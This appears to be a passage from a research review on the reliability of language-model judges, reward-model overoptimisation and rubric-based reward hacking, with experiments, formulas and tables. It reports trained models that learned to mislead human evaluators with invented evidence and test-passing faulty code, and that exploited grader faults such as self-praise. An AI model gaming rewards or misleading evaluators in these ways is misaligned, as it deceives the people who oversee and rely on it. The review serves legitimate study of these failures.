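Seeing two answers together can draw a judge's attention to the wrong differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* on four open-weight judge models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, learned or flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes.

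The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. All three styles had about the same effect. MT-Bench has no answer key, so some of the rewritten answers may really have been better.

A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, judges who scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared the two answers directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. Tripathi and colleagues then rewrote rule-breaking answers to sound more assertive. When an answer broke one or two of the three rules, the larger judges became much less accurate at comparing answers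 but stayed about as accurate at scoring them separately.

Rounding probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a judge allowed to use decimals would give a plain answer 5.1 out of 7 and an assertive version 5.3. In whole numbers both score 5, but in a comparison the assertive version wins. Rounding would also hide that 0.2 gap if it reflected a real difference in quality, so a coarse scale resists irrelevant features partly because it misses small differences of every kind.

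Rounding does not explain the results for answers that broke the rules. When judges scored answers separately, they rated most of these below the correct answers, so they could detect the broken rules. When comparing two answers, the same judges often chose the assertive one anyway, which suggests that seeing answers side by side gives tone more weight.

In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 picked better answers when it compared pairs than when it scored each answer separately. This seems to suggest the opposite, but nobody had rewritten the worse answers to make them more appealing, and the separate scores tied too often to be much help. Comparison is likely to help when two answers differ mainly in quality and to mislead when they differ mainly in style.

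Style can also change how models rank. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six older models on their MT-Bench answers, then had the answers of the three lowest-ranked models rewritten in a more assertive tone. Those models rose considerably in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, and less in one based on scoring each answer separately. The experiments included no proprietary judges, so the size of the effect may differ for the judge models that developers now use most.

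### Cycles and the choice of baseline

A judge can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X without making any random errors. Suppose a judge compares research proposals on three criteria and chooses the one that wins on more of them:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | X | Y | Z |
| Feasibility | Y | Z | X |
| Clarity | Z | X | Y |

Proposal X beats Y on novelty and clarity, Y beats Z on novelty and feasibility, and Z beats X on feasibility and clarity. In a knockout, whichever proposal sits out the first match wins. A Bradley–Terry fit to a round-robin gives all three the same strength, which is reasonable but does not show the cycle.

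*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how often such cycles occur on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. The study used four sets of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred on 21% to 23%, barely below the 25% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

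The order of the answers caused many of the cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed less often, and averaging them over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than using a random order. But some cycles remained even when all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, while allowing ties increased both.

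When the study averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models, but the choice of baseline still affected the ranking. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. Many of the changes may have been swaps between close neighbours.

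A round-robin removes the need to choose a baseline. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the reported Kendall correlations imply the following numbers of pairs ordered differently from the ranking on Chatbot Arena:

| Method | Without length adjustment | With length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin with a Bradley–Terry fit | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length corrected 17 or 18. The comparison is biased towards the length adjustment, because the study used a style-adjusted version of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

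The round-robin also requires many comparisons, since the hundredth model to join a leaderboard has to play 99 others on every instruction instead of a single baseline. The study proposes a Swiss-style method that works like a binary search, matching the new model with opponents near its current estimated strength. This takes seven opponents instead of 99, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round-robin. Agreement with an outside ranking is a better test of this method than the reliability coefficient, which adaptive pairing can inflate.

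Reported rates of cycles also depend on how researchers count them. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle among many answers to the same question. Each answer has more chances to be in a cycle when there are more answers.

Yu and colleagues also removed the judgements that caused cycles, about a fifth of the total, from the data used to train a smaller judge. This reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64% to 51%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Han and Kim's panel of judges also became more consistent on news summaries without any detectable gain in accuracy.

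### Random error and shared bias

A tournament averages out random errors, but not a bias that affects every match. Suppose a judge responds to an answer's quality q and also to its length L:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(qᵢ − qⱼ) + β(ln Lᵢ − ln Lⱼ)])

Here β measures how much the judge favours length. As the number of matches grows, each answer's estimated strength in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model approaches q + β ln L, up to a constant.

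More matches can then make the wrong order more certain. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.2 on this scale, but B's extra length is worth 0.4 to the judge. B has a 55% chance of winning each match. Its chance of being ahead is about 69% after 25 matches and about 99.9% after 1,000. Changing the format to a round-robin doesn't help, but adding judges with different biases could, because their errors would partly cancel.

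### Expert votes on research proposals

An analyst who knows the lengths of the answers can estimate β and remove its effect. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of computer science proposals. It tested 14 language models and ten research agents (five agent designs, each on two base models). For each task, a system received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a published paper and had to propose a new method. A group of 105 researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between two proposals, without knowing which systems had written them. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

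When two or more experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which seems too high for that rate of agreement. If about 11% of the verdicts were ties, as in the full data, alpha could hardly exceed 0.4. The ranking was stable despite the noisy votes, and rankings based on random halves of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one.

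Adjusting for length changed the ranking more than leaving out half the experts did. The first two columns of figures below cover only pairs of systems with similar ratings, and the last shows how much the ranking changed.

| Criterion | Experts chose the longer proposal | Model judges chose the longer proposal | Correlation between original and length-adjusted expert rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
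| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% | 0.84 |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% | 0.85 |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% | 0.79 |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% | 0.75 |

Some of the preference for longer proposals may be justified. The sample proposals from highly ranked systems contained formulas, algorithms and plans for experiments, while some from low-ranked systems read like abstracts. Adjusting for length removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding, so neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted ranking is clearly right. Showing experts the same idea written up at two lengths would help separate the two effects. The experts may also not have distinguished much between the five criteria, because systems' ratings on them all correlated above 0.95 with each other.

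Chen and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge the same pairs. Agreement with the experts on overall quality ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 50.6% for random guessing. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three models exceeded 60%. This is a serious weakness for anyone choosing which proposal to fund, because an idea that sounds plausible can be impossible to carry out.

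Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. But Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 72.6%, higher than the experts' 56.8% agreement with each other. The two measures may treat ties differently, so this doesn't prove that Gemini 3 Pro judges as well as another expert would. Still, disagreement among the experts probably explains some of the gap between 72.6% and 100%. The judges are also at least a generation behind current models.

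Most of the judges were fairly resistant to position bias. Chen and colleagues retested 11 of them on 500 pairs with the order of the proposals reversed. Ten gave the same verdict on overall quality 71% to 93% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. Qwen3-Max was the most consistent, at 92.5% of pairs, but it agreed with the experts on about 67%, slightly less than Kimi K2, which agreed with them on about 70% despite being consistent on only 83.8%.

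In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in presentation by having a language model summarise every paper under the same four headings (aim, main advance, methods and experiments) before the comparison. Given 269 pairs of similar machine learning conference submissions, GPT-5 picked the paper with the higher overall peer-review rating 82% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 55% of the time. In *Ideation Arena*, GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on only 64% of pairs.

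The uniform format may have helped GPT-5, but there are other possible explanations. Combining several reviewers' scores gives a steadier reference than a single expert's vote. The papers also came from conferences in 2024 and 2025, so the training data may have included some of them or their reviews. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were on close pairs, whose ratings differed by an average of only 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

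### A tournament of economics papers

A finished paper can rank high in a tournament because of its idea or its execution, and the ranking does not show which. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to separate the two using papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. The project's AI systems choose a policy question, collect and analyse data, and write a complete economics paper. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite makes pairwise comparisons among these papers and articles from two leading journals, and a rating system similar to Elo ranks them. The human-written journal articles won 83% of their matches against AI papers.

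Li scored 912 AI papers and 41 human ones on idea quality and execution. Two models trained on publication decisions rated each idea from a summary of 120 to 150 words that left out the results and most details of the methods. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated execution from the full paper, using a rubric with criteria such as data quality, robustness checks and writing. Execution scores had a rank correlation of 0.398 with the papers' places in the tournament, compared with 0.216 for idea scores.

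This may not show that a tournament rewards competent work more than an original question, because the execution score was more likely to match the ranking for other reasons. The same model graded execution and judged the tournament, so anything it tends to favour, such as a certain writing style, could raise both the score and the rank. The ideas were scored by different models, which had learned mainly from management research and saw only a summary. Li used the same model to grade execution for consistency with the tournament, but that choice makes 0.398 a poor estimate of how much the ranking depends on execution as human economists would judge it.

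The ideas may also have varied too little to affect the ranking much. About 96% of the papers came from the AI systems, and 74% of those used the same basic research design, which compares changes over time in places or groups affected by a policy with changes in those that were not. If most of the ideas are of similar quality, even a judge that considers ideas will rank the papers mainly on other grounds. Together, the idea and execution scores correlated at 0.422 with tournament rank, leaving more than four-fifths of the variation in rank unexplained. Some of that is presumably noise, and some may reflect qualities or biases that neither score measures.

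## Experiments that optimise against learned preference scores

Testing how a reward model holds up under growing optimisation pressure with human judges would take a very large number of votes, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a second, larger reward model instead. Later experiments have copied this design.

### The gold-model design

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a large reward model, the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth.
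2. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score counts as the preferred one.
3. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learn from these preferences without seeing the gold scores.
4. The researchers optimise answers against a proxy and record how the gold score changes.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, a tenth of which were reserved for validation. They usually optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. Because a model supplied the gold scores, the experiment could run best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 drafts per prompt, far more than people could judge.

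### The rise and fall of the gold score

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the average gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the formula for best-of-n selection using data up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

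With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. This table uses invented values, with α set to 1:

| Drafts (n) | Divergence in nats | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

In the third column, the best of 60,000 drafts is worse on average than the best of ten. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 148 drafts to about 24 million, so the selector would never reach it in practice.

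β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Proxies that saw 2,000 comparisons four times had an average validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for proxies that saw 8,000 different comparisons once and 0.693 for guessing.

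Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, so the larger model did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain or the same harm, so a developer can't take a safe divergence found for one method and use it for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

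### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gain over the starting model then obeys

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

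K is the divergence budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. When p is small, a comparison collected for one prompt rarely helps with another.

The proof derives the two limits separately. The starting model's choices are independent of the rewards, so they have average reward. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by δ takes δ²/2σ² nats, so K nats allow a shift of σ√(2K), and no other use of K nats raises the average further. The limit from the data follows from the number of responses compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. Choosing any other response brings no expected gain, because the data contain no information about it. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even with exact knowledge of their rewards, a selector could only take the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many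 normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, as in the Gaussian selection result.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a selector can achieve at least about 71% of this ceiling when both budgets are large. The selector compares every pair within a pool of √(2M) responses to get the pool's full ranking, then picks the highest-ranked suitable response. The result also holds when votes are noisy, provided there are enough of them.

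Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm of M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which would raise the gain by a factor of √2, or 41%. The full formula gives somewhat different figures, depending on p:

| Share of responses that suit a prompt (p) | Ceiling with 1,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 1,000,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.90σ | 5.39σ | 38% |
| 1% | 2.47σ | 4.45σ | 80% |

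The selector also has to optimise harder to benefit from the extra comparisons. When p is 1%, the lower ceiling corresponds to a divergence of 3.0 nats, or the best of about 56 drafts, and the higher ceiling to 9.9 nats, or the best of about 54,000. If the developer keeps generating 56 drafts, the extra 999,000 comparisons do not raise the ceiling, although they may bring the actual gain closer to it.

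The theorem explains why true reward can level off, but not why it would fall. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are worse estimates than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, generated 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets of ten sizes, starting at 600 comparisons, and applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

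A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold scores. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation respectively for the smallest proxy. This is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, at least in this setting.

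The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Over this range of data, the square root of ln M is almost linear in ln M, and for the smallest proxy a fit to ln M did about as well as a fit to its square root (99.0%, against 99.2%). The square root was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fitted lines also include a free constant, so a good fit confirms the shape of the growth but not the prediction that a thousandfold increase in data brings 41% more gain.

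A developer would probably gain less than the experiment suggests, because finding the best n required the gold scores. All the additional data came from new prompts, so the experiment did not test the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. Instead of training a language model with reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 existing responses in favour of those with high proxy scores.

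### Human approval and correct answers

Gold-model experiments cannot show whether people would notice the decline. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness separately, on tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

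For the reading task, the training reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how the study's evaluators checked code. Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program, and gave them three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program.

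| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on sudden changes in trained behaviour, gives the change for the first row as −1.8 points. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's own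 tests.

*The Policy Cliff* treats these results as confirmation that RLHF rewards the exploitation of human biases. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and are less convinced. The training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, or word fragments, when the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer. The reward models saw no passage at all and could not have recognised a right answer.

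Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code and got a similar result, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. The trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers. The researchers then supplied full passages to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

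When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the earlier slight fall in accuracy seems to have depended on the older model or the way it answered. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, in which the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

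*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defends the set-up as realistic. The team argues that popular training software often shortens texts and that human supervisors often lack the time to check a long source. The second argument has some merit, but the study's evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

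The original experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward cannot distinguish them from right ones, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. In the warfarin example, training with a reward model that has no medical knowledge could make a chatbot sound sure about drug interactions, while training with one that can recognise correct advice might improve the advice.

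### Remedies

The usual precaution is to limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A limit therefore helps only a developer who knows roughly where to stop. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about ln(pM), but nobody can observe p directly, and lowering p from 100% to 1% reduces the budget by 4.6 nats.

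Collecting new comparisons during training should help more, because the reward model then learns from the kind of answers the trained model now writes. If the total distance d is split into k rounds with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of β × d × ln k. At the distance where training with a single reward model would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. This forecast assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

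Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose three models score one draft 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 3.5, 3.4 and 0.2. Averaging selects the second draft. Pessimistic scoring, which here means taking each draft's lowest score, selects the first. This is useful because the 0.2 may reflect a fault that the other two scores don't. But if all three models overrate long answers, they will all give a padded draft a high score, and taking the lowest won't correct the error.

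Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scoring reduced the harm from over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and co-workers, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao: training on a reward model's best estimates can fail, but training on pessimistic estimates succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. That condition is hard to meet after heavy optimisation, because the optimised answers are unlike those in the comparisons.

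### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark before using it. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Five parts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises a reward model that strongly prefers one of them.

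A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how much it helps in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two, and *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, reports that reward models with higher scores also brought larger gains on programming and mathematics problems. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark and best-of-n selection both require the model to pick the best of several finished answers.

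Accuracy is a weaker guide for training, where the best choice of reward model also depends on the set-up. Malik and colleagues consider their benchmark a helpful signal for training but warn that choosing the highest-scoring reward model does not ensure a good trained model.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained versions of one language model with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users voted on them. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. This negative correlation may partly be chance, because each reward model requires a full training run and thousands of votes, so only a few can be tested this way. It could also be another case of Goodhart's law, if developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark.

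Frick and colleagues also measured best-of-n selection with answer keys instead of a gold model. They sampled 32 responses to each question and tracked how often the reward model chose a correct one as the number of candidates grew. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models chose correct programs less often with more candidates. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw in gold scores can therefore also occur in actual correctness, even with only 32 candidates.

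Some of these reward models could not reliably tell correct code from incorrect code. Given one correct and one incorrect program, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward chose the correct one 49% of the time and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%, where chance is 50%. On mathematics, they were right 65% and 73% of the time. A reward model with a good average across subjects can therefore still do harm when used to select answers in one of them. All these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on code.

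### The gold model is also a proxy

Gold-model experiments measure how well one reward model reproduces another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when a judge chooses an answer that only looks right.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the draft with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000 drafts, the highest-scoring was a sentence about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. By the experiment's standard, selecting from more drafts had improved the answer.

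Errors that the gold model and the proxy share make optimisation look safer than it is. If both score confident answers too highly, training will make answers more confident and both scores will rise, which the experiment will count as an improvement. This is a particular concern with the original study, in which every reward model had the GPT-3 architecture and the proxies were trained directly on the gold model's labels. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which should reduce the shared errors, but they also trained the proxies on the gold model's labels, so the proxies could still have picked up its biases.

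The gold model could also exaggerate the harm. Heavily optimised answers may be as far from its training data as from the proxy's, so it may give low scores to some that people would like. Such errors probably affect the exact position of the peak more than the shape of the curves, since Frick and colleagues found a similar decline using answer keys. It would be unwise to use the divergence at which gold scores peaked as a safety limit in a real system.

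Comparing the gold standard with human judgement gives some idea of its errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests a way of transforming rewards before training and uses language models as the final judges. Two of its authors checked one judge, GPT-5-nano, on 200 comparisons between the trained model's answers and reference answers. One author preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% of cases, the other in 71.5%, and GPT-5-nano in 68.5%. Each author agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the comparisons, and the two authors agreed with each other on 78%.

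By this measure the judge was almost as good as another person. But the measure pools 200 comparisons from all stages of training. If the judge agreed with people early on but much less towards the end, when reward hacking is most likely, the overall figure could still look reassuring. Reporting agreement separately for early and late stages would show whether the judge stays reliable as the answers change.

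## Experiments that optimise against rubrics

Rubrics might hold up better under optimisation than reward models, because a rubric states in words what a reward model has to infer from votes. Training on rubrics brings gains, but much of the evidence for those gains comes from model graders using other rubrics.

### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model on rubric scores for medical questions and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 0.3194, compared with 0.2489 for a model whose reward was a judge's single rating of each answer, a relative gain of 28%. But HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, so any habit that earns undeserved credit from rubric graders could have raised both the training score and the HealthBench score.

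In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. Their preference is stronger evidence than a second rubric score, because they compared whole plans. But they didn't judge the results of carrying out the plans, so a plan that merely looked thorough could still have won.

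### Exploiting the grader's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a model's progress comes from fooling the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large automatically generated collection. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but played no part in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

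Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
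| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without wrong credits becoming more frequent. If wrong credits add 39 points in every interval while correct credits fall from 61 points to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Something like this probably explains part of the rise, because the panel's scores under the weak grader rose at first and then levelled off. Using a larger model did not help. The rates for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

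HealthBench scores followed the same course. With the weak grader, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this lost 25% of the gain, but its scores give a figure of 19%. With the strong grader, the model ended at 0.316. The model trained with the weak grader still finished well above its starting score, so on this measure the later training was mostly wasted but did not erase the earlier improvement.

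An ordinary agreement study would have given little warning. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on answers from older models, the weak grader had a macro F1 of 76.3 and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had 80.2. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, so a developer might reasonably have accepted a loss of about four points to save money.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models describe and sort them. Three types of mistake were about equally common, illustrated here with criteria for the warfarin question:

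- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion asks for a warning about bleeding and the reason for it, and the grader accepts the warning alone.
- Reading in unstated content (34.6%): the answer says that ibuprofen is a bad idea, and the grader assumes that it has mentioned bleeding.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for signs of bleeding that need urgent care, and the grader accepts general advice to watch for side effects.

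The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each type. A designer could prevent some mistakes of the first type by putting one requirement in each criterion, although a grader could still misread the simpler criteria.

### Which faults a model finds first

Real graders have many faults at once, so it is hard to trace a model's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added known faults to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, an answer receives an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if it has a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed layout.

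They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score fell or stalled. The odds ratio in this table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was rarer in successful answers. The last two columns show scores on a test of the same kind of task.

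| Planted preference | Dataset | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Score with the fault | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
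| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Features that accompanied good answers tended to dominate the model's output earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, even before the model exploits the bonus directly. Six runs are too few to establish a rule. By the same reasoning, a model would easily learn to exploit a grader's preference for length, because longer answers are often better at first.

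Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, leaving both models worse than before training (42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on the instruction-following test). It would not have shown up in a pilot run of 300 steps. The experiment is weak evidence of how often hacking occurs with ordinary graders, because a bonus of 0.5 is very large when a score above 0.5 already counts as success.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

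A better grader does not help with faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

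| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

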